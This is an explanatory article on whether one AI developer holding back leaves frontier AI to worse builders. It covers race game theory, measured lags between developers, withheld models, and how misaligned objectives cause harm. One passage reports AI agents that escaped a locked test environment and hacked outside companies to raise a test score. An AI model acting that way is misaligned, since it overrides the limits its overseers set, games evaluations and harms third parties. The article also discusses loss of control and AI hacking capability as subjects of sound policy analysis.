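# Unilateral restraint from building advanced AI and the risk that others build flawed systems instead

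## What is the argument that holding back leaves AI to worse builders?

Unilateral restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) is one developer's decision not to build, train or release a system, with no promise that others will do the same. A developer here is a company or state able to build AI systems near the frontier, the capability level of the most advanced systems at a given time. Under collective restraint, several developers hold back on terms that bind each of them. The usual objection to unilateral restraint is that if the developer most worried about the risks steps aside, a less worried one will build the dangerous system instead, and everyone will have to live with it.

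Sam Altman made this argument in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, before co-founding OpenAI later that year. He wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). Anthropic, which was later founded by former OpenAI employees, now gives much the same reason for its own existence. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document about its Claude models, describes the company's work as a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

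### The argument in premises

Written out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. If the careful developer holds back, someone else will build the system anyway.
2. That someone, the successor, will take less care.
3. The successor's system will therefore do more harm than the careful developer's would have done.
4. By building first, the careful developer prevents that harm.
5. So the careful developer should build.

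The first premise is that if one developer declines to build a system, others will build it anyway. Both the likelihood and the timing matter. The premise holds whether a rival is three months or five years behind, but only the longer delay leaves time for a good deal of safety research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a rival would build it very soon. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he called the idea of stopping untenable because the recipe for powerful AI is so simple, and predicted that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped.

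Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that technologies are inevitable in this way. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her list is good evidence that economic value is not enough to get a technology built, but weaker evidence for unilateral restraint, since in most of these cases a regulator or a widely shared norm held back many parties at once.

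The next two premises concern the successor's flaws and use the terms "optimising system" and "misalignment". An optimising system searches for the actions that score highest on some objective. A navigation app, for example, searches for the quickest route. On a busy morning, that route may run down a narrow street past a primary school, and the app may send a few thousand drivers that way. The app is working as designed, but the residents, and probably most of the drivers, also care about the children crossing the road, whom the app's score doesn't take into account. Misalignment is this difference between what a system optimises for and what its builders or the public intend. A more powerful search tends to make misalignment worse because it finds more shortcuts of this kind.

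Something similar happened on a larger scale in July 2026. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have done catastrophic damage. He adds that milder incidents of this sort have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. This is a problem for any argument that relies on a sharp line between careful and careless builders. Who builds matters a great deal if care removes most of the misalignment, but Grace points out that a victory for the more safety-minded team is futile if nobody yet knows how to remove it. The question of how a system's flaws would shape the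 harm therefore applies to the careful developer's system as well as a successor's.

The fourth premise is incomplete because the successor will still have its own system some months after the careful developer finishes. Building first prevents harm only if the earlier system blocks the later one or protects people against it, or if its builder uses the lead (the time by which one developer is ahead of the next) to make later systems safer. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's post of August 2026, explicitly states the required assumption that the first superintelligent system can defeat any later one or prevent it from being built, so only the winner's alignment matters. Without that assumption, a careless runner-up can still cause the catastrophe, and the careful developer may only have made it happen sooner. The premise can be tested by asking when stopping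 alone lowers the total risk, and whether a careful developer should take the lead and pause later.

The four premises are about consequences, but the conclusion also depends on whether it is ethical to build something because others would build it anyway. A person could accept all four premises and still refuse to build, as someone might refuse to take part in a crime that will go ahead without them. The argument also compares building only with stepping aside alone. It leaves out a joint agreement and the possibility that others will follow whoever stops first. There are experiments and historical cases on that second possibility.

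### Forms of restraint

People who disagree about "stopping" often have different acts in mind, and replacement works differently for each.

A company or a person can stay out of the field altogether. Grace's list of ways to slow AI down starts with not devoting one's life or millions to advancing it. Those who stay out give up any lead and any influence over how the leading companies behave, but they also add nothing to the pressure on those companies.

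A developer at the frontier can pause, which means reversibly halting the training or release of more capable systems. Altman said that the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause its training. A pause can also come with conditions. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes one in which a company stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes training if nobody else pauses. This differs from a conditional commitment, which is a promise to hold back if named others verifiably do so too, because Irving's company stops before it knows whether others will.

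A developer can also hold back later, by building a system and not releasing it. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Withholding such a model keeps it away from attackers, but the company can still use it internally, and competitors learn from the announcement that the capability is achievable.

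When an employee resigns, the company will usually hire somebody else, so the direct effect on what it builds may be small unless the person is very hard to replace. Much of the case for resigning therefore rests on the publicity. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), several chief executives began to call for a slowdown after one of Anthropic's leading researchers resigned, though this does not establish that the resignation influenced them.

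Finally, a state can halt its own industry. The law binds every domestic company, so none loses ground to another, but the state is still acting unilaterally relative to other countries, and the worry about worse builders then applies to foreign states. The writer Scott Alexander uses "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA) for the view that companies, employees and countries should all stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. He opposes this view. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition and disagrees with him in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

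### Two games

Much of the dispute depends on which of two simple games the developers are playing. In both, two developers, A and B, each choose either to hold back or to race, which means developing as fast as possible without waiting for safety work to catch up. The numbers represent how good each developer considers an outcome, with A's number first.

The first game is the prisoner's dilemma:

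| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that does best whatever the other player does. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Joint racing is also the game's only equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone.

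If only A holds back, A gets 0 points and B gets 4. That is one point less for A and three more for B than if both race. B can see that A has stopped but keeps racing, because racing gives it 4 points and stopping would give it 3.

The assurance game, which many writers call a stag hunt, differs in a single respect: racing alone now yields 2 where it yielded 4.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
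| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither developer has a dominant strategy any more. If B holds back, A does best by holding back too (3 against 2), but if B races, A does best by racing (1 against 0). The two equilibria are joint restraint and joint racing, and both developers prefer joint restraint. If A alone holds back, A still gets 0 and B gets 2. But B can now gain a point by stopping too, if it sees that A has stopped and can still change course.

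When neither can see what the other is doing, A has to decide based on *q*, its estimate of the probability that B will hold back. In the assurance game, holding back is worth 3*q* to A on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so holding back is better when *q* exceeds one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 1 + 3*q*, so racing is worth one point more however much A trusts B.

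Many writers call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma without checking whether the payoffs fit. Axios does so because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, while a company or country that slows alone risks defeat. Both statements can also be true in other games. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if a developer would still want to race after everyone else had reliably stopped.

Whether a player should build AI depends largely on how likely and how bad a catastrophe is. In one of Grace's games, a player who builds loses 1 unit, a lone builder who survives takes 10 units from the other side, and any building brings a 50% chance that everyone loses 10. Building alone is then worth −1 on average, compared with 0 if nobody builds. If the other side is building, joining in is worth −6 and abstaining −10. Each player therefore does best by matching the other, as in the assurance game.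 If the chance of catastrophe is very small, the same game becomes an ordinary arms race.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* calculates how high the risk of catastrophe must be before building alone is worse than nobody building. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the damage from a catastrophe and *p* the probability that a newly built system causes one. Building alone is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, and the value is 0 if nobody builds. Building alone therefore stops being attractive when *p* rises above *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

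The formula is simple, but its inputs are guesses, and each developer makes its own. Suppose two developers both think catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and the other at 2%. The worried developer would stop if its rival did, but the rival would keep racing either way, and stopping alone gives the worried developer a payoff of 0. Fuller models of AI races let developers choose how much safety work to skip, and are relevant to when stopping alone lowers the total risk.

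In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace argued that AI may differ from a classic arms race. In a classic arms race, two sides spend money on weapons and neither gains an advantage, but a side that stops spending loses. Either side could, at least in theory, get ahead and win. With AI, she wrote, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", and in that case rushing can be the losing move. Whether a party should rush also depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one party's safety work protects everybody, and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster.

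Grace compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully. One person reasons that sprinting might break the ice, but that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might go for it. Bob can reason in the same way, which the numbered premises leave out. The analogy is less useful to someone who can see that Bob is already running, because standing still will not keep the ice from breaking. Grace's remedy is to talk to Bob, by making commitments that others can check and lobbying governments for rules and agreements. She also argues that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but matters a lot to the researchers and investors involved, who are also the people most likely to describe the situation as a race.

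### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

Company leaders make this argument most often, and lately with more qualifications. In September 2026, in an essay mainly calling for slower progress, Amodei wrote that not building either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". On 30 November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage. The added condition is a significant concession, because the case for building then depends on the safety of the careful developer's own system as well as on the carelessness of others.

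China hawks see the Chinese state as the worse builder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024, and American companies and policymakers commonly fear that a slowdown by the United States alone would let China take the lead. People in the AI safety community worry more about which companies respond to criticism. Alexander argued some years ago, in Grace's summary, that criticism mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless ones build advanced AI first.

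One can accept much of this and draw another conclusion. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies state that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier, and they do not infer that their employers should race.

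Others reject the argument more directly. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects to the step from "we are the good guys" to "so we should accelerate", even when thoughtful people take it. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers it far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the offer of a deal is serious. He still accepts the argument in part, and would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing, if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race regardless.

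## If one developer stops, how soon does another build the same thing?

A developer thinking of stopping needs to estimate how likely others are to build the same system and how long they would take. The delay depends on how far behind the others are and on whether the developer's decision to stop changes how fast they work.

The delay when one developer stops depends on its lead and on how fast the others then work. Suppose the leading developer stops when it is *L* months ahead, and everyone else then works at *s* times their former speed. The successor system arrives *L*/*s* months after the leader's would have. With a four-month lead, the delay is four months if the others keep their old speed, five if they slow to 80% of it, and just over three if they speed up by a quarter. If the leader never returns, the effect of the speed change accumulates. After *T* months, the frontier is *L*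 + (1 − *s*)*T* months behind where the leader would have taken it, counted at the old pace. If a developer with a one-month lead stops for good and this slows the rest by 10%, the frontier is 3.4 months behind after two years, with 2.4 of those months due to the slower pace. Researchers have measured *L* many times but have rarely measured *s*.

### The gap between the leader and the next developer

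The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. On 23 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place at 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic then took the lead with Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, which scored a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November). Its lead over OpenAI lasted about a week. By the middle of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra had joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, and Hong (2026) treats the two as its joint leaders in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

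Training a model of this size takes months, so OpenAI could hardly have built GPT-6.2 Astra in response to Fable 5.2. If Anthropic had chosen not to build Fable 5.2, the public would probably have had a model about as good a week later.

Gaps this small are close to the limit of what the index can detect. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, although the two had the same rounded score. The order also depends on the skill. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra first took the overall lead, Claude Fable 5.1 was still three points ahead in software engineering. A developer can also fall back for a while. Google spent most of 2026 further from the frontier than it had been in February, then gained nine points between early September and mid-October.

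All these figures use release dates, so they may understate the leading developer's actual lead. A company that waits four months to release its best model looks four months less advanced than it is.

### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Nobody can recall it afterwards. For someone worried about misuse, the release date of an open-weight equivalent may therefore matter more than the launch date of a rival company's paid service.

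*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag for each major open-weight model by counting the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as high on one common index to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, by which time the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. The lag is shortest at release and grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so a typical capability can be expected to stay out of free circulation somewhat longer than the figure at release.

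Average lags are a little longer. Epoch AI puts the mean lag since January 2026 at four months, or eight points on its index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, based instead on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete.

The estimated lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer figure is probably nearer the truth. Estimates can differ even for a single model's lead. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind in July 2024, a gap that dates back to the release of GPT-4o that May. On SemiAnalysis's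 average of four benchmarks, no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December, about seven months after GPT-4o's release.

Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, compared very differently with American models depending on the test. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks in July 2026, and Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week later, the British and American government testing institutes published their own results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). On a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in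 cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

Even a gap that wide may close quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, did about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months in October, based on Epoch AI's own cybersecurity index.

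Extrapolating the narrowing lag to zero would be a mistake. Dborin's *Prediction* extended the trend and forecast that an open model would be at the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found a lag of 93 days.

### American and Chinese developers

According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every model at the frontier of its index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months. The data end in December 2025.

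Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the best American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the remaining difference as 2.7%. A small difference in scores is compatible with a lag of several months, because when the best models cluster near the top of a test, half a year of progress can amount to a few percent. The lag is the relevant measure of how soon another developer could replace one that stops.

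### Four systems that developers held back

These gaps come from ordinary competition, in which no developer was holding back. In other cases, a developer had a working system and kept it from the public.

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released a smaller version and a paper on the method. On 22 August, 189 days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists from Brown University, released a model the same size as the one OpenAI had withheld. They had adapted another group's public code and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released its own full version that November.

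Google showed its conversational model LaMDA in May 2021 but did not open it to the public. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on it, left that year and founded Character.AI, which let the public talk to its chatbots from September 2022. OpenAI's ChatGPT followed on 30 November, eighteen months after LaMDA's announcement. This is the longest of the four delays, but Google's restraint may not be the main reason for it. Few companies then saw a large market in chatbots, so few were hurrying to build one.

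Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT about seven months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that a rumour of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI in the autumn of 2022, shortly before OpenAI's leaders told employees to launch a chatbot within weeks. If the rumour influenced that decision, Claude's existence added to the pressure on OpenAI even though Anthropic had not released it.

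The delay was far shorter in 2026. Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and limited it to a small group of users because of its skill at hacking. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general release sixteen days later, on 23 April. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's results for both models. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview on 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. AISI also tested them on a simulated attack against a company network with no active defenders. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two.

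The Decoder took this as a sign that Anthropic could have skipped the extra caution. Sixteen days is indeed little time to repair software before OpenAI started selling the same capability. Open-weight developers took longer. In October the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, still scored 160 against 165 for Mythos Preview. But it was already good enough to be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which it worked backwards from published security fixes and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each and without human help. Open-weight developers took months longer mostly because they were behind the frontier. Anthropic's decision may have lengthened the delay a little by preventing other developers from learning from the model's answers.

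In all four cases the developer continued its research. The delays therefore show how long one company can keep a capability from the public by not releasing it, but they are much weaker evidence of what would happen if that company left the field.

### What a leader's exit does to the followers

A developer that shuts down loses its staff, and some of them will join rivals or start new ones, as the LaMDA engineers did. Its customers have to buy from somebody else, which gives other developers more revenue and more users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that revenue draws further investment. More users also help, because companies may be able to train models directly on their feedback. Investors and suppliers of computing power would look for other developers to fund and supply too. The kind of pause Irving describes avoids much of this, because the company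 keeps its staff and products.

Followers also lose access to the leader's new papers and can no longer practice distillation, which means training on the leader's outputs. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at writing attacks. A model trained on a leader's answers may learn least in the areas where the leader's model refuses to answer.

If a leading developer stops, the developers behind it also lose the proof that something can be done. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning and did not publish the training recipe. Raschka's figures put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind the proprietary frontier at its release in January 2025, and o1-preview had come out exactly 130 days earlier. DeepSeek had to work out its own recipe, but it knew that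 a working one existed.

Matching a leading model also seems to take much less computing power than building it first. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released nearly six months earlier, is eleven times as high, though Epoch AI marks that estimate as speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150. Part of the reduction in computing power must come from general improvements in training methods that would have happened anyway, and nobody has separated that part from what Moonshot learned from the leaders.

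Researchers have measured well how far behind the followers are, and roughly how much it costs them to follow, but nobody has measured how their speed changes when a leader withdraws. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 were too brief to show it. My best guess, based on the mechanisms, is that the effect would differ by follower. A rival one week behind doesn't much need the leader's papers and could take on its staff and customers, so it would probably speed up. A developer half a year behind that relies on distillation would lose more, but only if every leader stopped. If Anthropic alone withdrew, OpenAI and Google would still supply papers, model outputs and proof of what can be built.

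### Is replacement inevitable?

The answer depends partly on how many developers could do the job. Epoch AI's data allow a count for the spring of 2026:

| Developer | Country | Best released model | Release date | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 |
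| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 20 April | 150.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 149.9 |

Four American companies were within five points of each other, and three Chinese companies were within ten points of the leader. Meta's model matched a level that Anthropic and OpenAI had both passed two months earlier, on 5 February. Moonshot's model matched a level that Google had passed five months earlier. The list has since grown to include Amazon, with Ergo. The computing capacity needed to join it is also spreading. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months.

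With this many candidates, replacement is likely even if no particular developer can be counted on to build the system. If one of the seven stopped and each of the other six had an even chance of building it within a year, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%. This calculation assumes that the six are independent, but they are not. They depend on the same few chip suppliers and similar methods, and a technical obstacle or a change in the law could stop several at once, as happened with most of the technologies on Grace's list.

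The evidence is also limited because every recorded lag is for a level of capability that some developer had already reached. Nobody can observe how long the others would have taken without a leader to follow. This hardly matters at present if a single company stops, since its closest rivals are working towards the same level on their own and would get there within weeks or months. It matters much more if all the leaders stop together.

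That is what would happen if the United States halted its own industry. Four of the seven companies in the table would drop out, along with Amazon, and the successor would probably be Chinese. Judging by the record up to 2025, Chinese developers would need between four and fourteen months to match the last American models. After that they would have no foreign leader to learn from and, at least at first, far less computing power. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Purely as an illustration, if Chinese developers started seven months behind and worked at half their former speed, they would match the last American system after fourteen months, and after three years the frontier would be 25 months behind where it would have been without the halt.

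Several things could shorten that delay. American researchers might emigrate, the Chinese government might spend more once the lead was within reach, and chips that American companies no longer wanted might go to Chinese ones if Washington allowed the sale. Amodei's prediction that authoritarian countries would carry on is therefore plausible as a claim about how likely another developer is to replace one that stops. But they would not necessarily carry on at the same pace, and a two-year delay is very different from a one-week delay.

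A Chinese halt would have almost no direct effect on the frontier, because American developers are already ahead, but it would affect which models people can download. Without Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on Raschka's index in December 2026 might well have been Ergo, and the lag behind the proprietary frontier would have been 177 days instead of 93.

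## How would the flaws of a successor's system shape the harm?

If one of the leading companies stops, another will probably have a comparable system within weeks or months. The argument for building also assumes that this successor will be worse. It could be worse in at least four ways, which differ in whom they hurt and whether anyone can undo the damage.

### Four flaws

Suppose a city lets an AI system decide how much water to pump, how to treat it and where to send it.

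The system's objective may omit something people value. If the city scores the system on cost and water pressure at the tap, it may drain the river that feeds the reservoir, because the score doesn't depend on the river. This harms people who rely on what the objective omits, such as farmers downstream, who often had no say in writing it. The city can add the river to the score once somebody notices, but it can't bring back a fish species that has died out. As with the navigation app's shortcuts, the damage grows as the system's search becomes more powerful.

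The objective may also favour the system's builder and harm everyone else, for instance by supplying the builder's data centres before people's homes. In principle this is the easiest flaw to correct, since the builder could change the objective at any time, but the builder has the least reason to do so. The more capable the system is, the harder it is for others to force the change. A council can dismiss a company that runs its water supply, but it may be unable to dismiss one that also runs its police and banks.

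If a system has weak safeguards against misuse, an attacker may be able to use it to learn which valves to open, and the attacker chooses the victims. If the model's weights are public, nobody can recall it after an attack. The Decoder reports that AISI warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from the growing hacking capabilities of open models. This harm rises in steps, because a model adds little for attackers who are already more skilled, while a more capable one gives the same skill to everyone who can run it. Defenders can run it too, so the damage depends partly on whether they can fix weaknesses faster than attackers find them.

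Finally, the operators may have poor control of the system, meaning that they can't reliably watch, correct or switch it off. The harm can reach anybody, including the builder, and is reversible for as long as the operators can still switch the system off. A weak system that escapes control is a nuisance, but people might never regain control of one that is more capable than they are. Poor control also makes the other flaws harder to repair, because the city's engineers can add the river to the score only if they can still change it.

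People who fear different flaws often want different things from a careful developer. A company can limit misuse by restricting who uses its model, so someone who trusts that company and distrusts its rivals has a reason to want it to build advanced AI first. Restricting access does much less against a system that its own operators can't control. Someone who mainly fears loss of control wants more time to understand the system, and racing leaves less time for that.

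### How optimisation magnifies an omission

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove what happens to the things an objective leaves out. In their model, a person cares about *L* features of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only *J* of them. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, so eventually the robot can raise one feature only by lowering another. Each feature has a minimum value.

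Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise a feature that counts, so it would not have finished optimising. The proof does not assume the robot is malicious, and it holds for any method of optimisation.

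Suppose people value two things and have 100 units of resources to divide between them, *x* units for one and *y* for the other. The value to them is √*x* + √*y*, so the first few units of each matter most. The best split is 50 and 50, which scores 14.1. An objective that counts *x* double, 2√*x* + √*y*, leads to a split of 80 and 20, with a true value of 13.4, only 5% below the best. An objective that omits *y* leads to a split of 100 and 0, with a true value of 10, which is 29% below the best.

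The theorem describes the end point, but a weak system may stop well before it. Suppose people start with 20 units in *x* and 80 in *y*, and a system that ignores *y* moves as many units to *x* as it can.

| Units in *x* | Units in *y* | System's own score, √*x* | True value, √*x* + √*y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (start) | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 9.7 | 12.0 |
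| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The system does good until it reaches the even split, and people are no worse off than at the start until it has moved 60 units. A tester who saw only the weaker versions would reasonably conclude that the objective was good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in a model of a system that recommends videos and articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but put only the first two in the objective. Total value rises, then levels off and falls. It eventually falls whichever two of the four the designers choose.

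In the square-root example, the worst outcome is still worth 10. The paper's second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall so low that its loss outweighs every gain. If the value is instead log *x* + log *y*, it falls without limit as *y* approaches zero, which might be appropriate if *y* stood for food or breathable air. Counting *x* double still does little damage, because it leads to a split of about 67 and 33, but ignoring *y* is catastrophic because it lets *y* fall to zero.

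The harm from a successor's omission therefore depends on what the objective leaves out and how far the system can optimize. The theorems also assume that the robot pursues one fixed objective indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can keep gaining if the person instead revises the objective at regular intervals, and the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. Another remedy is to make the robot leave the omitted features unchanged, so that any increase in its score is a real improvement, although they accept that this is hard when nobody can list everything that matters.

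These remedies suggest one way a careful builder could do better, even though every builder's objective omits something. It could move slowly, look for side effects and keep the ability to revise the objective. A racing builder would have less time for this.

### When the objective favours its builder

Suppose *x* is the resources that serve the builder and *y* is the resources that serve everyone else. The 5% loss from counting *x* double then falls entirely on everyone else. Compared with an even split, the value to the builder rises from 7.1 to 8.9, while the value to everyone else falls from 7.1 to 4.5, a loss of more than a third. If the objective counts the builder ten times over, the builder gets 99 of the 100 units and the total value is 10.9, not much better than if the objective omitted everyone else.

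More capability can still help people to whom the system gives less weight. Suppose the system can turn 100 units of resources into 400. If it counts the builder double, everyone else gets 80 units, worth 8.9 to them, which is more than the 7.1 they got from an even split of 100. If its objective omits them, they get nothing however much there is to share. A selfish builder in full control of its system might therefore be much less dangerous to others than a well-meaning one whose objective omits something vital. This comparison assumes that the builder keeps giving other people some weight once it no longer needs their work, taxes or votes.

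A small error in the weights can also ruin the result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent passes a stepping stone on the way to a goal that earns a large reward. After each visit to the goal, the agent must wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose the objective mistakenly rewards the stepping stone too, at one twentieth of the goal's reward. If the wait is 100 steps, going for the goal earns about one hundredth of the full reward per step, while standing on the stepping stone earns one twentieth. The agent scores highest by staying on the stepping stone forever and never reaching the goal. Depending on how the task works, a successor's objective could therefore be nearly right and still produce nothing of value.

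### The least worried developer goes first

A successor may be worse even if no developer is careless. The reason is the unilateralist's curse, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named and described in 2016. It arises when several parties want a good outcome, any one of them can act alone, and each uses its own judgement to decide whether to act.

Suppose a system is unsafe, and each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%.

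The developer that goes ahead also tends to be the one that most underrates the risk. Suppose the five developers each estimate the system's net value, and their estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true value. The highest estimate will be too high by 1.16 standard deviations on average, and the developer that made it is the most likely to build. This supports the premise that the successor will take less care, even if no developer is greedy or incompetent.

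By the same arithmetic, if one developer steps aside and four remain, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead falls only from 41% to 34%. If the developer that left had unusually good judgment, with a 2% chance of error, the chance falls from 36% to 34%. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that each party give weight to what the others think, for instance by acting only if a majority would. One developer can adopt that rule by itself, but the rule protects everyone only if the most optimistic developer adopts it too.

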